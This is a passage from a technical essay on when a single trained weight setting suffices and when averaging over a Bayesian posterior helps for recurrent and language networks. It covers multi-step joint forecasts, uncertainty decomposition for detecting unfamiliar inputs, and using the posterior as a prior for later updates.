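A cold posterior's temperature suits one kind of input and one way of scoring, so none of this makes it a better description of what is known about the weights. The regression results suggest that it will be too confident on unfamiliar data. That may be acceptable for someone who only needs next-word forecasts on familiar text. In that case, a best temperature close to zero strongly suggests that a single weight setting would be enough.

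A best temperature of exactly 1 does not prove that the approximation is good either, because errors can cancel. In the regression with two weights, the independent Gaussian doubled the variance on familiar inputs. If a programming mistake had also counted every observation twice, that variance would have been 0.010, the correct value, and the best temperature in the sweep would have been 1. The variance on unfamiliar inputs would also have been 0.010, which is a hundredth of the correct value there.

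## Deciding whether one weight setting is enough for next-step prediction

One weight setting is enough when its forecasts are close to those of the posterior average, however wide the posterior over the weights is. If the next symbol really follows the averaged forecast $\bar p$, using a plug-in forecast $\hat p$ instead adds an expected loss of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_k \bar p_k\log\frac{\bar p_k}{\hat p_k}.$$

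*Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) uses the same identity for binary sequences. The 0.21 nats that the plug-in prediction lost in the one-weight network is a divergence of this kind. How small it has to be depends on what the forecast is for. In compression, every hundredth of a nat makes the compressed data longer on average. For someone who acts only when a probability passes a threshold, the divergence matters only if the two forecasts fall on different sides of that threshold.

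### The second-order correction

Let $p_k(w)$ be the probability of symbol $k$ after a given history, $\bar w$ the posterior mean of the weights, and $S$ their posterior covariance. Near $\bar w$,

$$p_k(w)\approx p_k(\bar w)+g_k^\top(w-\bar w)+\tfrac12(w-\bar w)^\top H_k(w-\bar w),$$

where $g_k$ contains the first derivatives of $p_k$ and $H_k$ the second. Averaging over the posterior removes the middle term, because $w-\bar w$ averages to zero, and leaves

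$$\bar p_k\approx p_k(\bar w)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H_kS).$$

The difference therefore depends on how sharply the prediction bends in the directions where the posterior is wide. A direction that the forecast ignores has no curvature, so any amount of uncertainty there adds nothing. If we call the correction $\delta_k$, the expected loss from leaving it out is about $\frac12\sum_k\delta_k^2/p_k$. (With the MAP estimate in place of $\bar w$, there is also a first-order term, $g_k^\top(\bar w-\hat w)$.)

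For two symbols the forecast is $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the logit, the score for +. If the posterior gives $z$ a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, MacKay's approximation to the average is

$$\bar p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

In Sadatsafavi and Riley's clinical simulations, this formula performed almost identically to numerical integration. The table uses $m=2$, which gives a plug-in forecast of 0.881.

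| Spread of the logit, $s$ | Second-order average | MacKay's average | Expected loss of the plug-in forecast (nats) | Draws needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.00006 | about 75 |
| 2 | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0.04 | about 4 |

At a spread of 0.3, the difference would be undetectable in almost any application. At a spread of 2, the second-order formula overcorrects (the exact average is 0.775), and the plug-in forecast is clearly overconfident. A shop that reorders stock whenever the chance of selling out exceeds 80% would make the same decision with the plug-in forecast as with the exact average at a spread of 0.3, but a different one at a spread of 2.

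The last column comes from the sampling error of a finite average. With $K$ draws and $s=0.3$, that error worsens the prediction by about $0.0046/K$ nats, so an average of 10 or 20 draws predicts worse than the single setting at the centre of the posterior. When the spread is small, averaging predicts better than the centre only with more than about $4/\big(s^2(2p-1)^2\big)$ draws, and this number grows as the posterior narrows.

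MacKay's formula assumes that the logit is centred on its plug-in value, which may not hold in a recurrent network. In the one-weight network, the state after a long run of + symbols approaches $1/(1-w)$, which is 2 at $w=0.5$. Its derivative there is 4, so a posterior standard deviation of 0.075 for $w$ gives a logit spread of 0.3, and MacKay's formula gives a forecast of 0.877. But the state grows faster than linearly with $w$, which raises the average logit to about 2.045. The full second-order correction includes both the spread and this curvature, and the averaged forecast is 0.882, slightly more confident than the plug-in value of 0.881.

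### How quickly the gap closes

In a textbook model with a fixed number of weights, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the posterior for large $N$ as a Gaussian around the maximum-likelihood estimate with covariance $I^{-1}/N$, where $I$ is the Fisher information per observation. The theorem requires $I$ to be non-singular, meaning that moving the weights in any direction changes the predictions (*Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics*, 2025).

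The covariance $S$ then shrinks as $1/N$, and so does the correction $\delta_k$. Averaging reduces the expected loss by an amount that depends on the square of the correction, so this benefit shrinks as $1/N^2$. The estimated network's distance from the truth shrinks only as $d/(2N)$. Doubling the data therefore halves the remaining error but divides the benefit of averaging by four. This is why the Bayesian predictive, MAP and maximum likelihood have asymptotically equivalent errors in regular models (*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, 2020).

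The clinical simulations roughly follow this pattern. Sadatsafavi and Riley fitted logistic regressions with seven predictors to random subsets of a heart-attack trial. With a flat prior and a 2% treatment threshold, averaging improved the value of the treatment decisions by 0.040 on their scale with 250 patients, 0.0125 with 500 and 0.003 with 1,000, so the gain fell by a factor of three to four with each doubling. The plug-in forecast would have needed 520 patients to match averaging with 250. A Gaussian prior with its width estimated from the data reduced that to 295, so a better prior gave most of the benefit without any averaging.

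### What one long sequence adds

These results are stated in terms of the number of independent observations. A single long series can play the same role if it is stationary and its dependence fades over time (mixing), the two conditions that Zhang and colleagues required. *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier and Kengne, 2025) quantifies how much dependence weakens the error bounds for feedforward networks drawn from a posterior and trained on data from a Markov chain. It shows that the usual bounds hold with $n$ replaced by $n\gamma$, where $\gamma$, the pseudo-spectral gap, measures how quickly the chain's dependence on its past states fades.

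In one of their examples, the inputs come from two sources, and the chain switches between them with probability $q$ at each step. For $q\le\frac12$, the factor is $4q(1-q)$. At $q=0.5$ every observation counts in full, while at $q=0.05$ the factor is 0.19, so 10,000 observations count as 1,900. At $q=0$ the series never leaves its first source, so the network learns nothing about the other, however long the series runs.

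Alquier and Kengne also scale their posterior's temperature by $\gamma$, because their loss need not be a true likelihood. The sequence likelihood of a correctly specified recurrent network does not need this scaling, because the chain rule already accounts for the dependence between time steps.

A recurrent point estimate can also converge to the best possible forecast. *On the rate of convergence of a deep recurrent neural network estimate* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2020) bounds the error of a least-squares fit, assuming that the target has a recursive structure and the inputs are independent of one another. The rate at which the bound shrinks with more data doesn't slow when the memory is longer. For a target with two derivatives and one input per step, a thousand times more data reduces the bound about a hundredfold, compared with sevenfold for a generic regression on the last ten inputs.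 Both figures leave out logarithmic factors, which are large. The recurrent network's bound contains $(\log n)^6$, which is about 100,000 at $n=1{,}000$.

### Consistency for sparse recurrent networks

The closest result to a guarantee for a posterior over recurrent weights is the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. Besides stationarity and fast mixing, it assumes that:

- each value is a function of a fixed number of earlier ones, plus Gaussian noise of constant variance;
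- a sparse recurrent network can approximate that function, with a number of connections that grows more slowly than the data;
- the first layer's activation function is bounded, as tanh is;
- the prior is the two-Gaussian mixture with the extremely narrow component.

Under these conditions, the posterior probability of all networks whose predictions are further than a multiple of $\epsilon_n$ from the truth vanishes exponentially fast. Apart from constants and the error of the best sparse network,

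$$\epsilon_n^2\approx\frac{rH\log n+r\log L+s\log p}{n},$$

where $r$ is the number of connections the task needs, $H$ the number of layers including the output, $L$ the largest layer's width, and $s$ the number of inputs used out of $p$. Take 100 connections, one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and ignore the input term. The right-hand side is then 0.25 for 10,000 observations and 0.0035 for a million. The network's million or so other weights enter only through a logarithm.

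They also prove that the forecasts become Gaussian around the right answer, with a variance proportional to $1/n$. Their practical method, which relies on this result, trains one network to the MAP estimate, removes small weights, and forecasts with the rest. A Laplace step then gives an interval whose variance is the noise variance plus a term divided by $n$, so uncertainty about the weights changes the interval's width but not the forecast.

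One experiment used simulated series of 10,000 values with noise variance 1, in which each value depended on some of the previous seven. A network with 1,000 hidden units that read one value at a time kept an average of 357 of its million recurrent connections and had a squared error of 1.056. When it read the last 15 values at once, it kept none of its recurrent connections and had an error of 1.017. The error of 1.056 exceeds the noise variance by 0.056, which corresponds to 0.028 nats per prediction, so averaging over weight settings could not have gained more than that.

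In two-step-ahead forecasts on hospital records, their LSTM's 90% intervals contained the true value 90.8% of the time. The intervals from an LSTM with Monte Carlo dropout were a twentieth as wide and contained it 1.2% of the time. Intervals that narrow presumably account for the disagreement between dropout masks but not for the noise in the data.

### Redundant weights

Ordinary trained networks aren't sparse, and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem fails for many of them. The simplest case is a linear unit that multiplies its input by $u$ and its output by $v$. The forecast depends only on $uv$, so the Fisher information is singular, and even with unlimited data the posterior stays spread along a curve, as it does for the spare units in Rügamer's networks.

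The product of the two weights behaves like one ordinary parameter. Its posterior standard deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, and the expected excess loss is $1/(2N)$. Watanabe's singular learning theory generalises this parameter count. The Bayesian forecast's expected excess loss is $\lambda/N$ to leading order, where the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) describes $2\lambda$ as the effective degrees of freedom.

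In a linear state-space model, a matrix updates the hidden state at each step. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (2025) proves that the posterior over the standard matrices of such a model cannot have the Gaussian limit, because any change of coordinates for the state gives the same behaviour. The posterior does have the limit when the model is written in a canonical form that removes this freedom, so the failure comes from the choice of parameters. A weight setting of a tanh network generally has only isolated equivalent copies, made by changing the signs of units or reordering them. The posterior around each copy can therefore have its own Gaussian limit, but only if the task needs every unit.

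Hidden units that the data don't need can also preserve the advantage of averaging over weights. Maximum likelihood still chooses the input weights for such a unit that best fit the noise. The posterior instead spreads over all possible input weights, and their effects largely cancel. The resulting gap can be of order $1/N$, the same order as the remaining error, so more data need not shrink it relative to that error. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* finds that the three methods are no longer equivalent, and that the Bayesian predictive is better. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) warns that the maximum-likelihood estimate of a singular model often diverges.

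That is a good argument against pure maximum likelihood, which few people use. Weight decay, dropout and early stopping all constrain the search for weights. The theory also concerns the limit of large $N$, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that its arguments don't directly apply when weights far outnumber observations. The 650-unit LSTM has 6.8 million recurrent weights and 929,000 training words, so those arguments don't directly apply to it.

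### When every setting is wrong

No weight setting of a small recurrent network describes English exactly, so the posterior narrows around the settings with the smallest KL divergence from English. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version of this in 2012, but neural networks violate the conditions of their proof, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*.

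Averaging the forecasts of several weight settings can predict better than any one setting, because the average can be a forecast that none of them makes. Suppose setting A always gives + a probability of 0.9, setting B always gives it 0.1, and the source is a fair coin. Each setting has an expected loss of 1.20 nats per symbol. An equal mixture forecasts 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.69.

Bayes' rule does not preserve that mixture, though. Each + multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and each − divides them by 9. After 100 tosses the two counts typically differ by about 10, which makes the odds about 3.5 billion to 1 for one setting or the other. The posterior predictive's expected loss is 0.69 nats with no data, but it ends up close to 1.20 in about nine cases out of ten. Anyone who suspects this problem can instead use stacking, which chooses the mixing weights by held-out loss.

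Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give an exact identity in which the average excess loss of an ensemble's members equals the spread (the loss that averaging removes) plus the excess loss of the ensemble itself. Only the spread shows up as disagreement among the members. If they all agree, any one of them will do as well as the average, but they may all be wrong in the same way.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

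Recent measurements of how this disagreement shrinks come from transformers and image classifiers, and they don't show the textbook $1/N$ rate. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) trained image classifiers on growing subsets of their data and estimated the uncertainty with dropout, ensembles and samplers. Disagreement usually followed a power law in the size of the data set, but the exponent changed unpredictably with the architecture and training settings. When dropout was combined with an optimiser that seeks flat minima, disagreement rose with more data. In Phi-2, a pretrained language model fine-tuned with a Laplace approximation over its adapter, uncertainty stayed flat as the subsets grew.

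Disagreement grew with ResNet size under IVON, stayed roughly flat under dropout, and fell slowly with vision transformer size.

Rosso and colleagues conclude that having "so much data" is typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. Their evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on whether to average over weight settings. Much of it uses dropout at a fixed rate, which keeps adding noise regardless of the data. Also, disagreement between members measures how much averaging improves on a randomly chosen member, and a central weight setting may already achieve most of that improvement.

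*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) avoids the first problem by comparing image classifiers with an oracle that knows the true class probabilities. The distance from the oracle kept falling as a power law in the number of training images, even where the total loss had levelled off. Averaging could recover at most this distance, so a flat loss curve is a poor reason to assume there is nothing left to gain.

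Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 pairs of public transformer language models of similar size, some differing only in random seed, and also trained their own character-level models. The spread between networks fell with network size $d$ as $d^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0.08 and 0.20, so making the networks ten times larger leaves 63% to 83% of the gain from averaging. In the character-level models, training on more than about 25 bytes of data per weight barely changed the spread. Independently trained networks aren't posterior draws, which may be why their spread doesn't shrink as a posterior's would.

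Samples drawn around one trained network probably understate how much averaging independent networks could help. This is consistent with the larger gain from separate starts in the Shakespeare transformer experiment. Networks that shared the first half of training and then continued on differently ordered data lost about 63% of the spread, according to a fitted curve. With 90% of the training shared, they lost about 82%.

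### A test to run

Theory can't settle the question for a particular network, but a modest experiment can:

1. Set aside a continuous stretch of the data, preferably the latest, since randomly chosen symbols would have close neighbours in the training set.
2. Train the ordinary network as well as possible, with tuned dropout, weight decay and stopping time.
3. Fit the approximate posterior and record the held-out log loss of its mean. The mean is meaningful only for an approximation that stays near one copy of the network.
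4. Average the probabilities of 2, 5, 10 and 20 samples, each with its own hidden state.
5. Repeat everything with about five training seeds and record each method's gain seed by seed.

Here is an invented result, in nats per symbol, in which the ordinary network's loss has a standard deviation of 0.004 across seeds.

| Forecast | Held-out log loss | Passes per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.520 | 1 |
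| Posterior mean | 1.505 | 1 |
| 2 samples | 1.523 | 2 |
| 5 samples | 1.508 | 5 |
| 10 samples | 1.503 | 10 |
| 20 samples | 1.5005 | 20 |

The posterior mean beats the ordinary network by nearly four standard deviations with no extra computation per forecast, so fitting the posterior was worthwhile. Using twenty samples lowers the loss by another 0.0045 but takes twenty times the computation. The loss with $K$ samples follows $1.498+0.05/K$, so even unlimited sampling would lower it by only 0.007 relative to the mean. One weight setting is enough here for most purposes, and the posterior mean is the right choice, as it was for Fortunato and colleagues on the Penn Treebank.

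Averaging the weights of independently trained networks doesn't give a useful network, so their averaged predictions are compared with those of a typical member. The gain still missing after averaging the predictions of $K$ networks again shrinks as $1/K$. Two networks therefore give about half of the possible gain, which is why Ravanbakhsh and colleagues double the spread of a pair. If averaging two networks gains 0.003 nats, averaging an unlimited number would gain about 0.006.

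A gain smaller than the variation between seeds can still be real if it appears for every seed. But training several networks and keeping the best on validation data could give a similar improvement. If the true losses follow a Gaussian distribution across seeds, the best of two networks is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations better than average, and the best of five 1.16. This takes extra training but no extra computation at prediction time.

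The other baseline is a larger network. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with single transformers of the same total size or training compute. Most ensembles had higher loss, although the gap generally narrowed with scale. Four sampled LSTMs should therefore be compared with one LSTM that has twice as many units per layer, since it has about as many recurrent weights as the four combined and needs only one hidden state.

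## Longer forecasts, unfamiliar inputs and later updating

The held-out log loss in the test above scores one symbol at a time. A weight setting can do well on it and still give a bad probability for a whole run of symbols, or give no sign that its input is unlike the training data. Further training on new data can also erase what it learned. All three problems depend on how the plausible weight settings differ from one another, and a point estimate discards that information.

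### Runs of outcomes

Suppose the components in a batch share an unknown failure rate $\theta$, and the posterior mean of $\theta$ is 0.1. The probability that the next component fails is then 0.1, regardless of the rest of the posterior. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* shows that longer forecasts depend on more than the mean. If the rate is known to be 0.1, the probability of four failures in a row is $0.1^4 = 0.0001$. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the mean is still 0.1, but the probability is $(0.01^4+0.19^4)/2$, or about 0.00065.

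The probability of $k$ failures in a row is the posterior average of $\theta^k$, so a forecast $k$ steps ahead needs the posterior's first $k$ moments. For two failures,

$$\mathbb E[\theta^2] = (\mathbb E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

and the plug-in forecast is too low by exactly the posterior variance. In the example it gives 0.01 when the right answer is 0.0181. Someone who knows only the mean can say very little about four failures, whose probability could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1. The upper end applies if either every component is bad or none is.

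The loss from ignoring uncertainty about the success rate starts small and grows with the forecast horizon. After two failures in five trials, with a standard weak prior, the plug-in forecast loses 0.0026 nats when predicting whether the next two trials both succeed and 0.021 nats when predicting whether the next four all do.

*Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* also claims too strongly that the averaged forecast beats the plug-in forecast whatever the true rate is. With a uniform prior, no data and a true rate of exactly one half, the plug-in forecast gives each of the four possible two-trial outcomes its correct probability of 1/4, while the averaged forecast gives two successes a probability of 1/3. The averaged forecast is better on average over rates drawn from the posterior, but it can be worse at a particular rate.

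### One weight setting per generated sequence

The network whose weight is −1, 0 or 1 shows the same effect. With equal priors and the data + + − + +, the posterior probabilities are 0.477, 0.213 and 0.309. To find the probability that the next two symbols are + +, multiply the two next-symbol probabilities under each weight, then average:

$$0.477\times0.269\times0.881 + 0.213\times0.731\times0.731 + 0.309\times0.953\times0.982 = 0.516.$$

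Redrawing the weight from the old posterior at each step averages the probabilities before multiplying them, which gives $0.579\times0.880 = 0.510$. The two answers differ because redrawing ignores the evidence that the first + gives about the weight. That + raises the probability of $w=1$ from 0.309 to 0.509, which makes a second + more likely.

The difference of 0.006 hardly matters, but it grows. The table gives the probability of an unbroken run of + symbols. In the "redrawn" column, each new draw recomputes its hidden state from the start of the sequence.

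| Length of run | Weight held | Weight redrawn at each step | Maximum-likelihood weight, $w=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.510 | 0.237 |
| 4 | 0.374 | 0.267 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.296 | 0.039 | 0.0007 |

Nearly all of the 0.296 comes from $w=1$, where the state is a running total and each + makes the next one more likely. Redrawing the weight almost never gives $w=1$ ten steps in a row.

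For any recurrent network, the joint forecast is

$$p(x_{t+1:t+k}\mid x_{1:t}, D) = \int \Big[\prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_{t+j}\mid h_{t+j-1}, w)\Big]\, p(w\mid D)\, dw,$$

with the product inside the integral. To sample from it, draw one $w$, generate all $k$ symbols with that $w$, and draw a new $w$ only for the next sequence. This is the counterpart at prediction time of the rule that one draw must last through a whole training segment.

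Sales forecasts have the same problem. Suppose daily sales vary around an average level with a standard deviation of 10, and the level itself is uncertain by 3. The standard deviation for tomorrow's sales is 10.4, close to the plug-in forecast's 10. For the total over ten days, it is 44 if each simulated future keeps its own level. It is only 33 if the level is redrawn every day, and 32 for the plug-in forecast. A shop that stocks up for ten days at a time would hold too little if it used either of the two smaller figures.

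Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, call the two kinds of averaging an expectation of products and a product of expectations. They also show how to get the first kind one symbol at a time, by weighting each network by the probability it gave to the text so far:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\sum_m p(x_{1:t}\mid w_m)\,p(x_{t+1}\mid h_t^{(m)}, w_m)}{\sum_m p(x_{1:t}\mid w_m)}.$$

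Strictly, this reweighting also applies to a prompt that was not in the training data.

In their experiments, though, the product of expectations did slightly better. Ten transformers translating English into German scored 30.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when averaged at every token and 29.9 when averaged over whole sequences. A single network scored 28.8. Six speech recognisers had a word error rate of 4.2% when averaged at every token and 4.5% when averaged over whole sequences. Malinin and Gales suspect that the search procedure explains the difference, since it builds each output from token-level choices. The fair coin in the previous section suggests another explanation. If every network is wrong in its own way, averaging over whole sequences reweights the networks and soon favours one of them almost exclusively, while averaging at every token keeps the mixture.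 Holding the weight setting fixed through a sequence is the right rule when the posterior contains the truth, but it may not be the best rule for an ensemble of wrong networks.

*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine sampled language models without multiplying their probabilities. Each model writes several complete outputs, and the method returns the output most similar to the others. With four models writing ten outputs each, this takes 1,600 comparisons, or 400 if each model's outputs are compared only among themselves. Because the method doesn't need access to probabilities, it also works on models available only through a commercial interface. It improved the outputs, and more so when the models' predictions were more diverse.

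### Decisions that depend on several outcomes

Joint forecasts matter most when someone has to act on them. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films to a viewer who is one of two types, without knowing which. Film 1 appeals to one type and film 2 to the other, so each has a 50% chance of pleasing the viewer. Films 3 and 4 have broader appeal, at 62% each. If the service picks the films with the highest individual probabilities, it recommends films 3 and 4, and there is a 13% chance that the viewer likes neither. If it recommends films 1 and 2, the viewer will almost certainly like one of them.

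They also consider a gambler facing $K$ slot machines. All but the last pay out half the time. The last either always pays or never does, with equal probability. The forecast probability of a payout on the next pull is 0.5 for every machine, so a gambler with only those forecasts has no reason to prefer any of them. The gambler should try the last machine first, because one pull reveals whether it always pays.

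Wen and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on an approximate joint forecast instead of the exact one lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the approximate forecast from the exact one. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, this bound is 0.2, which is a weak guarantee, but next-step accuracy provides no such guarantee. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, prove that a network can have a small next-step loss and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

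They found the same gap in image classifiers. They attached a small extra network, the epinet, to a trained classifier. It takes the classifier's last hidden layer and a random index, and adds a correction to the scores. Holding the index fixed across several images corresponds to holding a weight sample fixed. On ImageNet, the epinet barely changed the loss on single labels, but its joint loss was lower than that of an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer than twice the weights of a single network. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared methods on artificial classification problems. After tuning, the methods predicted single labels about equally well but differed clearly when predicting ten labels together.

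There is a catch in these comparisons. When the inputs are high-dimensional and drawn at random, it can take a very large number of simultaneous predictions before joint loss tells the methods apart, so Osband and colleagues used a special sampling scheme for their test inputs. Sequences should need less help, because the symbols in one stretch of text share a history. For a recurrent network, the natural addition to the next-step test is to score held-out stretches of $k$ symbols with

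$$-\log \frac1K\sum_{m=1}^{K}\prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_{t+j}\mid h^{(m)}_{t+j-1}, w_m)$$

and compare this with the plug-in loss on the same stretches.

A theoretically better posterior may still lead to worse decisions. Van der Vaart and colleagues tested game-playing networks on Deep Sea, a task designed to reward exploration, where uncertainty estimates should help the most. An ensemble of MAP estimates solved it more often than networks sampled from the posterior at $T=1$.

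### Splitting the uncertainty

The entropy of a forecast measures how unsure it is about the next symbol. With several draws from the posterior, total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb E_w\big[H[p_w]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_w\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\bar p)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $p_w$ is one draw's forecast and $\bar p$ is the average over draws. The epistemic part equals the information about $w$ that the next symbol is expected to provide, and it is zero when all the draws agree.

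If the three-valued network starts a new sequence with the posterior from + + − + +, all three weight values give + a probability of 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats and none of it is epistemic. At the end of + + − + +, the total is almost the same, 0.68 nats, but 0.22 of that is epistemic, because the three values give + probabilities of 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95.

In 2024, Duffield and colleagues used this split to detect unfamiliar text with Llama 3, a transformer. They trained its last attention layer on science textbooks, once in the ordinary way and ten times in parallel with SGHMC. They gave the models 100 scientific statements with the last word missing, in English and in Samoan. The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one, so 0.5 is chance.

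| | Score from total uncertainty | Score from epistemic uncertainty | Next-word loss, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| One fine-tuned model | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| One SGHMC chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten parallel SGHMC chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Someone choosing by next-word loss would have picked the single fine-tuned model and missed the better detector. The difference in loss is only 1.4 standard deviations of the single model's variation across seeds. Two thirds of the improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 came from averaging, and one third from the split. With 100 statements in each language, each score has a sampling error of about 0.02 to 0.03, so the evidence that the split helps is modest.

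The single chain's epistemic score of 0.17 is far worse than chance because its samples disagreed less about Samoan than about English. Duffield and colleagues think the chain stayed in one region of the posterior, so its samples were nearly identical. A posterior approximation that covers a single region may therefore be worse than none for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it produces a number that can be mistaken for epistemic uncertainty.

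Samoan is also an easy test, and it can be detected in another way, from a text-predicting network's loss on the words in its input. The single fine-tuned model's loss on the missing words was 9.87 in Samoan, against 4.20 in English. Duffield and colleagues did not compare the ensemble with a detector that tracks this loss, which requires only one weight setting. Such a detector would raise false alarms on text that is familiar but hard to predict.

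### When disagreement helps, and when it doesn't

Malinin and Gales had found a more striking case in 2020. Given French or German sentences, their English-to-German transformers often copied the input to the output with high confidence. Detection scores from total uncertainty were therefore below chance, at best 0.27 for French and 0.41 for German. Scores from a measure of disagreement between the ten networks, the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_w)$, reached 0.81 and 0.89. On English sentences with the words shuffled, the best scores were 0.845 from total uncertainty and 0.969 from disagreement. (The entropy rise that Fortunato and colleagues measured on reversed text did not separate the two parts.)

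Disagreement wasn't always the better signal. The two kinds of measure detected unfamiliar speech recordings about equally well. Total uncertainty was best at finding the ensemble's own mistakes in translation and speech recognition, presumably because an ambiguous sentence is easy to get wrong even when all the networks agree about how ambiguous it is.

Later replications on language models are scarce. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) notes that relatively few studies have tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in large models. The closest result for recurrent networks comes from Toure and Stephens's 2026 air-pollution experiment, where disagreement between draws could be used to detect data from another city only when the posterior allowed correlations between weights.

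There are also theoretical objections. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) says that disagreement between posterior samples tracks the distance from the true distribution when the model is well specified, but not when it is misspecified, as language models are. It also says that these models' parameters have no posterior, which is an overstatement because any likelihood and prior define one. But its main objection is sound, because the epistemic term stays near zero when all the samples make the same mistake. *Position* (2026) argues that a full account of uncertainty needs joint distributions. It cites other position papers that call current epistemic methods fundamentally incomplete and argue that supervised classifiers answer the wrong question for detecting unfamiliar inputs. HMC's poor accuracy on corrupted images is another reason not to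 expect a more exact posterior to be safer on unfamiliar inputs.

Some methods separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty without sampling weights. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains one network to predict pairs of answers to the same question. If conditioning on the first answer changes the network's forecast of the second, the network lacked information it could have learned. A single weight setting can therefore represent epistemic uncertainty, but training requires two independent answers per question, and ordinary text rarely contains two independent continuations of the same passage. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) computes a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty by adding well-chosen extra queries to a language model's prompt. The bound applies to the uncertainty about the task that remains given the examples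 in the prompt, and the network's weights stay fixed.

### The old posterior as the new prior

The posterior can serve as the prior for later data, as it did after each symbol in the one-weight network, so a learner can still take old data into account after deleting them. A point estimate can't do this because it doesn't record how tightly the old data constrained each weight.

Wen and colleagues prove that this matters even to someone who cares only about next-step loss. Their theorem covers a learner that updates its parameters from each new observation and keeps nothing else. If the learner's total excess loss over the coming steps is at most $\epsilon$ nats, its parameters must retain all but $\epsilon$ nats of the information that the past data carry about the joint distribution of the coming outcomes. The theorem assumes independent inputs, which is false for a network reading text.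 The one-weight network still behaves as the theorem would predict, since the estimate $w=-1$ alone was not enough to update on a sixth symbol.

A Gaussian approximation makes the update easy. If the old posterior has mean $\hat w$ and precision (inverse variance) $\Lambda_j$ for each weight, training on the new data $D_2$ minimises

$$-\log p(D_2\mid w) + \tfrac12\sum_j \Lambda_j\,(w_j-\hat w_j)^2.$$

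This penalty pulls each weight towards its old value, and harder if the old data determined it well, whereas weight decay pulls every weight towards zero with equal strength. Suppose the new data alone would move a weight by 1, and the loss on those data has a curvature of 25 in that weight. If the weight's old precision is 100, it moves by $25/(25 + 100) = 0.2$. If its old precision is 1, it moves by about 0.96.

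Duffield and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, a transformer with 7 billion weights, by training a low-rank adapter of about 200,000 weights on one book after another. The books were published in 1900 or later and had between 100,000 and a million tokens each. They held out the last 15% of each book. After training on each book, they computed a diagonal Laplace approximation and used it as the prior for the next. Ordinary training on a new book quickly raised the loss on the first one. With the Laplace prior, the loss on the first book stayed low while the model learned three more, as did the average loss over all the books so far. They also trained a version on all the books together to show how well the adapter could fit all of them.

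After each book, training yields one MAP estimate, and the precisions are used only to protect that estimate during the next round. They double the adapter's storage but add no passes at prediction time, because forecasts are not averaged over the posterior.

Samples are much less convenient for later updating. Duffield and colleagues point out that a list of sampled weight settings has no density to evaluate at a new $w$, so it can't serve as the next prior. One can reweight the samples by how well they predict the new data, but if two samples differ by 0.01 nats per symbol, a thousand new symbols make the odds between them about 22,000 to 1. Nearly all the probability soon falls on the best sample. Fitting a Gaussian to the samples provides a density but introduces the errors of a Gaussian approximation. If the old data can be kept, retraining on all the data avoids these problems.

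### What each use needs

According to *Safe Probability* (2016), a simplified distribution that is terrible for some predictions can still be safe to use for others. A trained weight setting is such a distribution. The table lists the minimum each use requires, based on the evidence so far.

| Use | What to keep from the posterior |
|---|---|
| Next symbol, familiar data, narrow spread of forecasts | One central weight setting |
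| Next symbol, wide spread of forecasts | Enough draws to average, or a correction from the covariance |
| Probability of $k$ coin-like outcomes together | The first $k$ moments of the rate |
| Several symbols or days ahead | Complete weight settings, each held for a whole sequence |
| Choosing what to try next | Draws that give accurate joint forecasts |
| Flagging likely mistakes | The entropy of the averaged forecast |
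| Flagging unfamiliar input | Draws from separately trained networks, and their disagreement |
| Learning from new data after deleting the old | A centre and a precision for each weight |
| Learning from new data with the old data still available | Nothing beyond the data and the original prior |

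## Networks whose hidden state does the Bayesian updating

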